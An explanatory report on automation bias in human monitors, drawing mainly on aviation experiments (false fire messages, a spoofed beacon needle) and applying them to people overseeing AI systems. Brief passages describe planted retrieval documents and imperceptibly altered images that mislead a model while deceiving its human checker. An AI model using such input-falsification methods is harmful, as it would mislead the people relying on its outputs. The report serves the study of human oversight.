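# Automation bias when the instruments are false: what studies of pilots predict for people monitoring AI systems with spoofed inputs

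## Automation bias and the problem of false data

Automation bias means using an automated system's output instead of looking at the other information available. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in studies of pilots, but it can affect any monitor, meaning a person who supervises an automated or AI system and can override it. Monitors include an airline captain flying with the autopilot on, a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked, and an analyst checking a language model's answer.

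Most research on automation bias concerns automation that makes a mistake while the instruments around it stay correct. The problem is harder when somebody has falsified the data that feed the automation. The autopilot, the map and the terrain alarm may then all agree on the same wrong position. The obvious remedy is an independent check, which is a comparison with information that the same fault or attacker has not corrupted. The check works if people go back to relying on the system only when they should. That depends on what they can see, what makes them look and what they do when they find a disagreement.

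### Two errors and a standard for judging them

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center on several years of experiments, distinguishes two errors that result from the bias. One is the omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a crew might enter a new altitude into the flight computer, which drops the entry without an alert. The aircraft stays at the old altitude, and the crew doesn't notice because nobody checks the altimeter, which shows the old altitude.

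A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction or alert from the automation even though other information contradicts it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an example from a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder. Pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft, using an aid that indicated whether it was on the wing or the tailplane. When the aid was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and they did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

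Complacency, a related term, means checking an automated system too little. A monitor can be complacent for years without making an error if the system never fails. For AI systems, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The narrower definition is easier to apply because a researcher can observe whether someone looked elsewhere, whereas identifying over-reliance requires a judgement about how much reliance was right.

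The usual standard for that judgement is appropriate reliance, which means following the automation when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A pilot who ignored every alert would never commit a commission error but would still be dangerous. False data can also push people toward ignoring alerts. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* reproduces a list of possible effects on crews from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for pilots on interference with satellite navigation. The list includes mistrust of flight deck systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts.

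### From the sensor to the person

In an aircraft that navigates by GPS, the American satellite navigation system, a receiver computes a position from the timing of radio signals from several satellites. The flight management computer uses that position to steer along the planned route, and a screen shows the pilot the same position on a map. The weak point is the satellite signal. In the FAA's *GPS Interference* briefing, Christina Clausnitzer explained that the signals are very weak and carry no authentication or encryption, and that most devices accept whatever they receive. A false signal can affect more than the map, since position broadcasts and synthetic views of the terrain also use satellite data, as AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* notes.

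An AI system with a camera follows the same steps. The camera or scanner produces an image file, a model labels the image or marks a region, a screen shows the image with the mark, and a person accepts or rejects the result. How much the person's own inspection of the image helps depends on where the attacker altered it. If the attacker altered the file before one copy went to the model and another to the screen, the person sees the same false picture the model received. If the attacker altered only the model's copy, the person sees the genuine picture and can notice the model's error. An attacker can also change the pixels too slightly for a human eye to notice but enough to change the model's output. The model and the person then both receive the altered file, but the person can still read the picture correctly.

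A similar problem arises with text. Many language models answer questions using retrieval, in which software fetches outside documents for the model to draw on. The answer often includes links to these documents. If an attacker planted one of them, its link leads back to the false text. A reader who opens it can confirm that the answer matches its source, but not that the source is true. To check the source, the reader needs a record that neither the attacker nor the planted document has influenced.

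### Three arrangements

These chains can go wrong in three ways that matter for checking.

| Arrangement | What is false | What the monitor can compare it with | In an aircraft | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong advice, sound gauges | Only the automation's output | Gauges that show true values | A fire alert while the engine's instruments read normal | A model misreads a genuine scan |
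| 2. False input, separate sound source | The data that enter the automation | A source that the falsification did not reach | A false GPS position, with a working radio beacon on the ground | A forged document in the retrieved set, with a genuine register elsewhere |
| 3. Shared false source | The data that enter both the automation and the display | Nothing on that display, only something beyond it | A false GPS position drives both the autopilot and the map | An altered scan goes to both the model and the doctor |

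Checking an aid against a gauge does not make an error less likely if both draw on the same source and whatever corrupts one corrupts the other. The aid in Skitka's first experiment gave right advice 94% of the time, so before looking at a gauge, a person should put the chance of wrong advice at 6%. Assume for illustration that a separate gauge agrees with right advice 99% of the time and with wrong advice 1% of the time. If it agrees, the chance of wrong advice falls to 0.06 × 0.01 divided by (0.06 × 0.01 + 0.94 × 0.99), or about 0.06%. A gauge that shares the aid's source agrees whether the advice is right or wrong, so the chance stays at 6%.

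Some people who act on false data therefore show no automation bias. A commission error requires contradicting information within reach. A crew in cloud whose instruments all show the same false position has none, and closer attention to the screen would not help them. In clear air, the same crew could look out of the window or tune a radio beacon, and would then be in the second arrangement. Which arrangement a crew is in depends on the aircraft's wiring, which other sources are in range, and whether the crew know that those sources are separate.

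The classic experiments mostly tested wrong advice with accurate gauges. In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported waypoints on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always 100% accurate. The accurate gauges were useful because they gave every trial a correct answer that the participant could have found, so anyone who followed the aid against them had clearly made an error. Manzey and colleagues also used reliable readings in their simulated life-support system for a space capsule, where the raw data always unequivocally contradicted a wrong diagnosis.

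Some of Skitka's later studies, which used written scenarios, varied how reliable the gauges were. But a gauge that is sometimes wrong differs from one that an attacker has made agree with a false aid. The classic results are therefore good evidence about whether people look at other information and what they do when it is sound. They are much weaker evidence about what people do when the other information may also be false, or when they have to work out for themselves which source to believe.

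### Faults, jamming and spoofing

Industries use different terms for bad navigation data. In its guidance for airports on GPS disruption, ACI acknowledges that there is no common vocabulary, because different groups classify the same event differently. Three causes still need to be distinguished.

A random fault is an unintended failure, such as a sensor that sticks or drifts, or a bug in a program. It can occur at any time, and the error is unrelated to what the crew expects to see. Jamming blocks a signal, so data are missing but not false. The receiver can usually indicate that it has lost the signal, so the pilot at least knows that the position is unknown. Spoofing feeds a system false data that it accepts as genuine. The display still looks normal, or nearly so, and the automation gives no warning.

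Spoofing also differs from a random fault in that someone has planned it. An attacker can pick the moment, such as a busy approach or a night when cloud hides the ground and the crew cannot check the map against the view outside. An attacker can also make the data plausible, for example by starting from the true position and shifting it so gradually that no single step looks odd. A good track record offers little protection, because an engineer can use ten thousand correct outputs to estimate how often a component breaks, but not how often someone will have a motive to falsify its input. An attacker may well prefer a system that people have learned to trust.

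Many real cases are cruder than this. According to AVweb, the FAA's guide tells pilots to watch for signs such as jumps in the time, disagreements between positions and false terrain warnings, any of which can prompt a pilot to check another source. Such events are also no longer rare. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's air operations community, writes that reports of interference have risen significantly in recent years, with crews in Europe and elsewhere encountering both jamming and spoofing.

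### Why people stop looking

The most influential explanation attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until 2010, when Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both sets of experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single model. In their model, people have limited attention, and complacency appears when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. Checking reliable automation seldom reveals a problem, so people shift their attention to the manual tasks. When they use a decision aid, the same shift leads them to accept its answer without checking the raw data, or to glance at the data without taking them in. Omission and commission errors therefore have the same cause, and the person, the task and the system together determine how far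 attention shifts.

Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops through which experience with an aid changes how much people check it. People trust an aid more and see less reason to check it each time it proves right, but they lose trust and start checking more again when it visibly fails. In their second experiment, failures had the stronger effect. However, the corrective loop depends on somebody noticing the failure, and a successful spoof goes unnoticed. If the model is right, a monitor who has been deceived without finding out will check less the next time.

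Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers inferred complacency, arguing that a missed failure does not prove that the person monitoring was complacent. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so a competent person checks them in turn and will miss some events even when checking at a sensible rate. Calling that person complacent blames the operator for behaviour that, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

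In Skitka's task, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after 10 seconds if the participant did nothing. A participant who also had to attend to a joystick and a map might plan to glance at that gauge every 15 seconds. An excursion that starts at a random moment has a 10 in 15 chance of coinciding with a glance, so this participant would miss a third of them even while following the plan perfectly. Whether 15 seconds is too long depends on how often gauges go red, how serious a miss is, and how much each glance interferes with the joystick task.

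Skitka found that people with the aid missed far more unannounced events than people without it, which is strong evidence that the aid drew attention away from the gauges. But a comparison group cannot show whether people looked too rarely, since a person with a mostly reliable aid may have good reason to look less often. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addressed this by calculating the best sampling strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Earlier participants with constantly reliable automation had monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. This supports Moray and Inagaki, although the result depends on the penalties set in the model for looking and for missing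 events.

To meet the objection, a study would have to specify in advance where and how often a monitor should look, record where people look, and show that those who fall short of the standard are the ones who make the errors. Manzey and colleagues came close to this. Their simulation hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, then showed it for 10 seconds. For most faults, a known set of two to four readings confirmed or refuted the aid's diagnosis, with extra control actions needed for the most complex faults. The experimenters could therefore compare what each person checked with what they needed to check.

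Participants opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on average, but checked the most complex faults less thoroughly. Up to half of those with an aid still followed its first wrong diagnosis. Of these 18 people, 7 had checked incompletely and so were complacent, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed. In two earlier studies by Manzey and other colleagues, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those errors came from people who had not verified the diagnosis properly, so the proportions evidently vary with the set-up.

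The timing of the clicks offers a clue about the 11. Participants who caught the error spent much longer on a reading when it contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual, as if they were checking out of routine. To find out what such people had taken in, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. The answers suggested three causes of commission errors: an incomplete check, a complete check without awareness of what the readings said, and a deliberate decision to discount a contradiction the person had noticed. Moray and Inagaki's standard can identify only the incomplete check, because in the other two cases people looked at the readings as often as they should have. Telling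 those two cases apart requires evidence about what people saw and believed.

### Four questions for any case

Experiments, accidents and attacks differ too much for a single error rate to compare them. Four questions bring out what they have in common:

1. Which data were false, and where did they enter the chain?
2. What sound source remained within the person's reach?
3. What prompted the person to look at it?
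4. What did the person then do?

The first two answers determine which of the three arrangements a case belongs to. In Skitka's experiment, the aid's messages were wrong but the gauges were accurate. Only the instructions and their own routine prompted participants to check the gauges, and many followed the aid.

It is easy to overlook whether something prompted a person to check the data. When a pilot compares two positions because an alarm has sounded, that is no evidence that pilots compare positions unprompted, and a careful attacker will try not to set off the alarm. Similarly, an experimenter who asks a doctor to look for tampering gives a prompt that the doctor may not get on an ordinary working day.

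Researchers need to record in some detail what the person did, because someone can notice that two sources disagree and still resolve the disagreement wrongly. The monitor may reject the false source, reject the sound one, distrust both or carry on as before, and only the first is appropriate reliance.

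## The NASA-funded experiments on following a faulty aid

People miss some events whether or not a computer is helping them, so an omission error is evidence of automation bias only if the person would probably have noticed the event without the aid. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, had assumed in earlier work that aids make people less vigilant. She tested that assumption in the experiment with 80 students, which she ran with Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center. Half of the students worked without the aid, so the team could compare both groups on the same events.

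### One hundred events, with and without the aid

Each student practised for ten minutes and then flew eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Across the trials, 100 events called for a response. The student's symbol passed a waypoint 22 times, a single gauge went into its red zone 56 times, and three gauges went red together 22 times, which required the student to press a reset button.

The aid handled 88 of the events correctly. It gave no message for six others, and for the remaining six it gave a false instruction, such as to press a different button when three red gauges required a reset. The experimenters spread each set of six evenly over the three kinds of event. They counted an omission error only if the student did nothing, since a student who pressed the wrong button had evidently noticed something. They counted a commission error if the student followed the false instruction.

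Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions. Of the 39 students in this part of the analysis, one obeyed none and nine obeyed all six.

Skitka did not compare the groups on commission errors, because the unaided students had no instructions from an aid to follow. But subtracting those students' published average scores on the other 94 events from their average total leaves 6.01 for the six commission-error events, which is a perfect score apart from rounding.

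| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not report | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a false instruction from the aid | 2.08 | 6.01 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In discussing the results in the final report to NASA, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the six unreported events at 65%, but missing 2.44 of 6 means an accuracy of 59%. The team published the experiment in 1999 in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the journal paper and interviewed Skitka, gives omission rates of 41% with the aid and 3% without it, and a commission rate of 65%. The 65% in the NASA report is therefore probably the share of false instructions that students obeyed, reported by mistake as an accuracy. The totals in the report's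 table also suggest an error, since the aided group's scores add up to 88.67 only if they missed 2.44 events.

The aid did more good than harm. It added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled correctly and removed about 6 on the 12 it got wrong, a gain of 0.13 per event in the first group and a loss of 0.52 per event in the second. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop improving overall accuracy once it was wrong about 20% of the time.

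This estimate is rough. The unaided students scored 99% on the 12 special events but 82% on the rest, perhaps because unreported events were scored more leniently. The estimate also treats all events as equally important and assumes that errors are spread randomly among them, which would not be true of deliberate falsification.

On average, the students underrated the aid, so overrating it does not explain why they obeyed it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they estimated that its instructions had been right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Someone who believes almost one instruction in five is wrong has good reason to check the gauge before pressing a button.

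The aid did not help the students with the joystick either. The two groups tracked the target about equally well and rated the session as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high. This result fits poorly with Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model, in which people neglect automated tasks to concentrate on manual ones. If the students attended less to the gauges, they do not seem to have attended more to steering. They may have watched for the aid's next message instead, or simply done less. However, tracking scores varied a lot between students, which could hide a small improvement.

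Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This is suggestive, but it comes close to restating the result, because a student who had relied on the aid would truthfully say so.

Skitka's findings on perceived reliability are harder to use because the table and the text conflict. In the table, errors correlate negatively with the share of events that students thought the aid had missed or got wrong, which would mean that students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. In the text, Skitka concludes the opposite, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The table's version is more plausible, because a student has to check the aid to find out how often it fails, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on either.

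Skitka offered several explanations in the interview with Aviation Today. People like to take shortcuts, and they tend to defer to authority, which a computer may seem to have. They also put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and Skitka suggested that they may treat the computer as a member of the team. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone.

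### A second person, an order to check and a prompt

A second crew member adds another chance to notice a problem, but each person may leave the checking to the other, which is called social loafing. To test whether a second person helps, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran another experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the screen and worked on 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Over four trials, the aid again failed to report six events and gave six false instructions.

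The experimenters tested two other remedies at the same time. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Each crew also received one of three kinds of training. In all three, crews learned that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| What the training told participants | False instructions obeyed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
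| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check every instruction, and people with such aids tend to make omission and commission errors, which they can avoid by checking | 2.59 |

Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events and obeyed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either error. Ordering participants to check did not significantly reduce errors on its own. Teaching them about the two errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the study as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

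A second person may still reduce commission errors, even though the experiment found no significant difference. With 48 crews on each side of the comparison and scores that varied this much, it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true reduction of half an error, and it could reliably detect only a reduction of about one error or more. The same applies to the "Verify" prompt.

The result shows that the two students in a pair did not act as independent checks, even though their gauges were perfect. If each person missed 31% of unreported events, the average rate here, and the two missed them independently, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six events. An improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up in the results. Both students had other work, both saw the same messages, and both could reasonably expect the aid or their partner to catch a problem. Airline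 crews train together and divide their duties more carefully than two students do, but Skitka reports that a parallel simulator study with two-pilot crews also found automation bias. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. Later researchers tested second monitors in other settings.

It is easier to understand why the "Verify" prompt failed. The word appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't show which ones needed checking, and people could soon learn to ignore it. It also couldn't help when the aid failed to report an event, because the prompt appeared only with the aid's messages.

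Awareness training has a similar limitation. Someone who receives a false instruction knows when to look and which gauge to look at, so if they remember the lesson about commission errors, they can check the instruction against the gauge before pressing a button. To avoid omission errors, they have to keep scanning all the gauges while steering, even when nothing has happened. Participants were told to do this in training, but they missed as many unreported events as everyone else.

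The lesson on errors seems to have helped beyond the order to check. Participants who received both obeyed fewer false instructions than participants who received only the order (2.59 against 3.31). Hearing that people like themselves make a particular mistake may persuade people more than a rule does. Participants who had the lesson still obeyed 43% of the false instructions within an hour or so of it, and the experiment does not show how long the benefit would last. Later researchers separately tested a different kind of training, in which people experience an aid's failures during practice.

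### Failing to look, or looking and siding with the computer

A more prominent gauge would help people who make commission errors because they never looked at it, but would do little for people who saw the reading and trusted the computer more.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with a written scenario, in which students didn't have to check the gauges themselves. The 70 students imagined flying an airliner with two engines. They hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down. The distance to the nearest airport and the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied between decisions. Each source was described as right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, although parts of the report give the highest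 level as 99%.

With both readings in front of them, the students did not favour the computer overall. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. When the two were equally reliable, the students had no significant preference for either, and the distance to the airport made no difference. These results count against the idea that people discount gauges because they think computers know better.

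Individual students' scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically prefer gauges and others prefer computers. But students who followed the more reliable source and broke ties consistently would get the same scores. The computer was more reliable in 6 of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in 6, and the two were equally reliable in 6. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and chose the computer whenever they were equal, would side with the computer 12 times and with the gauges 6 times, for a score of +0.33. A student who instead chose the gauges whenever they were equal would score −0.33. The clusters may therefore reflect only how students settled ties.

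Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they fail to look. If people weigh both sources fairly when they can see both, those who obeyed a false instruction in the flying task probably had not taken in the gauge reading.

In the flying task, the aid's messages always called for action, while the gauges usually called for no action or a different one. Some commission errors might therefore come from a preference for action, regardless of which source calls for it. Two more scenarios tested this possibility. In one, about a nuclear power plant, 61 students decided whether to shut down a reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. The computer indicated the problem for half of the students, and the gauges did for the other half.

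Students followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and in only about 31% when it indicated that all was well but the gauges showed a problem. Their preference for a shutdown was stronger when a mistaken decision to keep running could release radioactivity. The result was similar when 69 other students read a scenario about a car with possible engine trouble. They tended to stop the car even on weak evidence if they were in a safe neighbourhood, but not in a dangerous one.

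This matters for falsified data because an attacker can create either a false alarm or a false all-clear. In these scenarios, people overruled a false all-clear more readily than a false alarm, provided they could see an accurate gauge. It also means that part of the 65% commission rate in the flying task may have had little to do with computers, since a person shouting the wrong instruction might have had some of the same effect.

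The written scenarios are weaker evidence about why people failed in the flying task. They show that students can weigh two conflicting sources sensibly when someone has pointed out the conflict, stated how reliable each source is and given them time to think. The students were not steering, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Changing the percentages from one question to the next also drew attention to them, which probably encouraged students to use them. People rarely know such figures in real work.

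Skitka's argument also works by elimination, so it depends on the list of explanations being complete. The list omits the possibility that people look at a reading without taking it in. The students could hardly have done this in the written scenarios, because Skitka checked that they understood both recommendations before they began.

Manzey and colleagues' simulated life-support system could detect all three. In their second experiment, 11 of the 88 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them but could not correctly report what they showed, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Asking students what the readings showed was a reasonable test of awareness, since only 4 of the 77 who caught the error had trouble recalling the readings they had checked.

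The numbers are small, but they support Skitka's view that discounting is rare. They also show why getting people to look is not enough, since four students looked without noticing. A system that records whether a doctor opened a scan, or a pilot called up a page of engine data, would have counted those students as having checked properly.

### Pilots and the false fire message

Students in a laboratory have little experience and nothing at stake, so professional pilots are a stronger test. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested pilots of airliners with electronic displays on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. According to Aviation Today, the simulator's displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the engine indication and crew alerting system, which shows engine data and warnings, displayed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had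 reminded the pilots before they flew that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire after the flight, they indicated that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots themselves judged that acting on a single fire warning was riskier than waiting, which undercuts the defence that a real fire is so dangerous that a pilot might reasonably act on one warning. That defence resembles the students' preference for shutting down a reactor that might release radioactivity. The pilots knew the rule and had heard about the other indicators shortly before, but they still broke the rule. Similarly, ordering students to verify every instruction did not significantly help them.

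The pilots also misremembered the event. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), Mosier describes how pilots "remembered" several indicators that had confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory. It suggests that experience can work against pilots, who may see what they expect to see. A pilot who has learned that a fire message comes with a high temperature reading and a warning light may believe all three were present after seeing only the message.

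Phantom memory does not reveal whether the pilots looked. They may have glanced at the engine instruments and misread them, or never looked and later assumed that they had. Click records from the study by Manzey and colleagues offer one clue. Three of the four students who had looked without noticing reported the normal nitrogen flow that the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, although the actual flow had been much lower. They had looked before giving these false reports, so expectation can distort a reading that someone has just seen.

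A crew's own account is poor evidence of what they checked. A pilot may sincerely report that other instruments confirmed an alarm when they did not. Investigators need recordings of the instrument data and, if possible, of where the crew were looking.

An older study also suggests that the layout of the cockpit affects whether pilots find contradictory evidence. In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani reported a full flight simulation that included the incident on which Skitka based the written engine scenario. The automated monitoring showed one engine as more damaged, while the traditional instruments showed the other. Aviation Today reports that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically.

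The students who read about a similar conflict showed no overall preference for the computer. This is consistent with the problem being mainly a failure to look at the instruments, because the written scenario gave students the gauge readings that a crew in a simulator has to find. A crew with a paper checklist presumably has to look at the instruments to work through the items, and an automatic checklist removes that reason to look. The comparison does not prove this explanation, since an automatic checklist may also seem more authoritative or speed up the decision.

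### Pilots who felt accountable

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick held some of the pilots in their study accountable for how they used the automation, but this made no significant difference. When the researchers later sorted the pilots by self-reported accountability, those who felt more accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This correlation doesn't show that organisations can improve checking by holding people accountable.

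Such a link could arise because feeling responsible makes pilots check more, or because careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. It could also arise if pilots who had just caught an error reported a stronger sense of responsibility than those who had missed one. The failed attempt to make pilots feel responsible does not settle the question, because they already knew that researchers were watching them, which may have left little room for more pressure. The finding does not support the idea that a manager can produce careful checking by announcing that people will have to answer for their mistakes.

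### Why agreement between displays was enough

In a later article, Mosier explains why sound instruments were so important to this work. The article distinguishes judging a belief by correspondence, or whether it matches the world, from judging it by coherence, or whether the available indications are consistent with each other. Pilots of early aircraft relied mainly on correspondence, for example by looking at the ground. Modern pilots often cannot check the world directly and have to compare displays. Mosier argues that this works because the systems are so reliable that pilots should be able to trust consistent displays, and that most errors come from failing to notice an inconsistency.

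The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg illustrates such an error. Investigators believed that the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They appear to have left the flight controls in a different mode, in which the setting "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate into mountains several miles short of the airport. The data were genuine and the instruments showed what the aircraft was doing, but the settings for the two kinds of descent looked much alike, and the crew did not notice the difference.

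A pilot who had learned to compare displays more carefully might have avoided that crash or recognised the false fire message in the simulator. But comparing displays would not reveal a false position that they all showed, and their agreement could even make the pilot more confident in it.

Mosier says pilots must combine agreement between displays with evidence from outside the electronics, such as smoke, sounds and the view from the window, because agreement alone is not always enough. For example, a landing can be consistent on every instrument and still end badly if a truck has stalled on the runway.

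## Pilots given a false navigation signal in a simulator

The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message could see accurate engine instruments. In two later experiments, researchers falsified the readings that pilots use to navigate and fly, and no alarm sounded. Other sources remained correct, so the pilots could still have found the error, but they had to notice that the sources disagreed and decide which was wrong while flying the aircraft.

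### A needle that swung too early

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, asked 22 pilots to fly an approach to Munich airport in a simulator, using radio beacons on the ground. A cockpit needle points towards the beacon the pilot has selected. When the aircraft passes over the beacon, the needle swings 180 degrees to point backwards. Pilots therefore take a swing to mean they have just crossed the beacon.

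On this approach, the pilots flew towards a beacon called MDF and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching it. Since they would never cross the beacon, the needle should not have swung. For half of the pilots, the experimenters made it swing 8 miles from the beacon. A pilot who believed the needle would think they had already passed the turning point and would turn left at once, 4.2 miles too early.

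The navigation signal was false, but the pilots had separate, reliable information to check it against. They could tune other beacons and find their position from where the bearings crossed, or descend below the cloud and look at the ground. The cockpit also had distance readouts, and the turning point was defined by distance from MDF. Gontar and colleagues describe falsifying only the needle, so the distance to MDF should still have read 8 miles when the needle swung.

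Each pilot made two test flights. On one of them, eleven miles before the beacon, the air traffic controller warned the pilot that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack that might have compromised your systems". The controller then banned further radio contact for security reasons, so the pilot could not ask for details. The warning was true only for the pilots who faced a simulated attack. Even for them it was slightly misleading, because it referred to the aircraft's systems, while the simulated attack was on a beacon on the ground.

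The pilots did not know the purpose of the study. The experimenters told them that it concerned cockpit design, and added three uneventful flights around the two test flights. They also disconnected the autopilot to keep the pilots busy. They tried to set a problem that about half of the pilots would fail to solve, so the failure rate does not indicate how often crews would fail in service.

### True and false warnings of an attack

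Gontar and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the pilot began the left turn after reaching the 3.8-mile point, and wrong if the pilot turned earlier. They excluded one pilot who did not meet the entry requirements, which left 10 in the attacked group and 11 in the other.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Workload, from 0 to 100 | Share of gaze on navigation instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
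| Attack, true warning | 7 of 10 | 42 | 39% |
| Attack, no warning | 4 of 10 | 49 | 47% |
| No attack, false warning | 8 of 11 | 37 | 23% |
| No attack, no warning | 11 of 11 | 24 | 27% |

Without a warning, six of the ten pilots given the false signal made a commission error by turning too early, apparently because they thought they had overshot the beacon. All 11 pilots with a normal needle turned at the right time.

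The published test of the attack's effect (p = 0.04) combines both flights, so it counts each pilot as two people. The same kind of test on only the flights without a warning counts each pilot once and gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the evidence that the false needle caused wrong turns is stronger than the published figure suggests. On the flights with a warning, the two groups did about equally well.

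The evidence on the warning itself is much weaker. Three more of the attacked pilots decided correctly with it than without it, but three fewer of the other pilots did, so the total was 15 correct decisions out of 21 with or without the warning. Neither change was statistically significant.

The experiment was too small to establish a change of this size. Because the same pilots flew with and without the warning, its effect is measured by how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. In the most favourable case, only three attacked pilots changed, and all three improved. If the warning made no difference, three changes would still all go the same way one time in four, as with three coin tosses.

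The true warning raised the share of correct decisions by 30 percentage points, and the false one lowered it by 27. If these differences are real, nearly half of such vague warnings would have to be true for them to improve pilots' decisions overall.

That standard is hard to meet when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target 1 flight in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1% of normal flights. In 1,000 flights, it would give about 1 true warning and 10 false ones. The ratio would be much better where spoofing is common. The break-even point is very uncertain because it depends on a net change of three decisions in each group. It also treats every wrong turn as equally serious.

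*Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005) describes a field experiment that points to a similar trade-off when people are alerted to manipulated business data in the systems they use. Traditional classroom training did not help them find the errors, but warnings that the data might be of poor quality did. Adding training shortly before the task helped them find still more, but it also led to more false alarms. The best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated data.

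### Workload, trust and where the pilots looked

Pilots rated their workload after each flight, and these ratings differed more clearly than their decisions did. Without a warning, the attacked pilots reported about twice the workload of the others. A true warning seemed to reduce their workload, although the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.049). A false warning increased the workload of pilots whose instruments were all working.

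Gontar and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the warning matches what the pilot sees. If the needle swings after a warning, the pilot has an explanation for it, but a pilot who then sees nothing unusual has to keep looking for a problem that does not exist.

The attack also reduced trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, unwarned pilots rated their trust in the system at 3.95 if they had been through the attack and 5.49 if they had not. They answered after the flight, so they may have lost trust only once they saw where the early turn had taken them. The questionnaire asked about the aircraft's systems, but the simulated attack was on a ground beacon, so the pilots lost trust in equipment that had not been attacked. A pilot who distrusts the whole aircraft after such an event may doubt instruments that are working correctly.

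An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked in the 25 seconds after the needle swung, or at the same point in the flight if it did not. Without a warning, the attacked pilots spent 47% of their looking time on navigation instruments, compared with 27% for the others. These pilots did not neglect navigation, whereas Skitka had attributed most commission errors to a failure to look at other information.

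This does not show that they checked the needle against a reliable source, such as the distance to MDF, because the category combines the heading indicators, the distance readouts and the map. The wrong decision may also have caused the extra looking, since a pilot who has just begun an early turn has to watch the heading to fly it.

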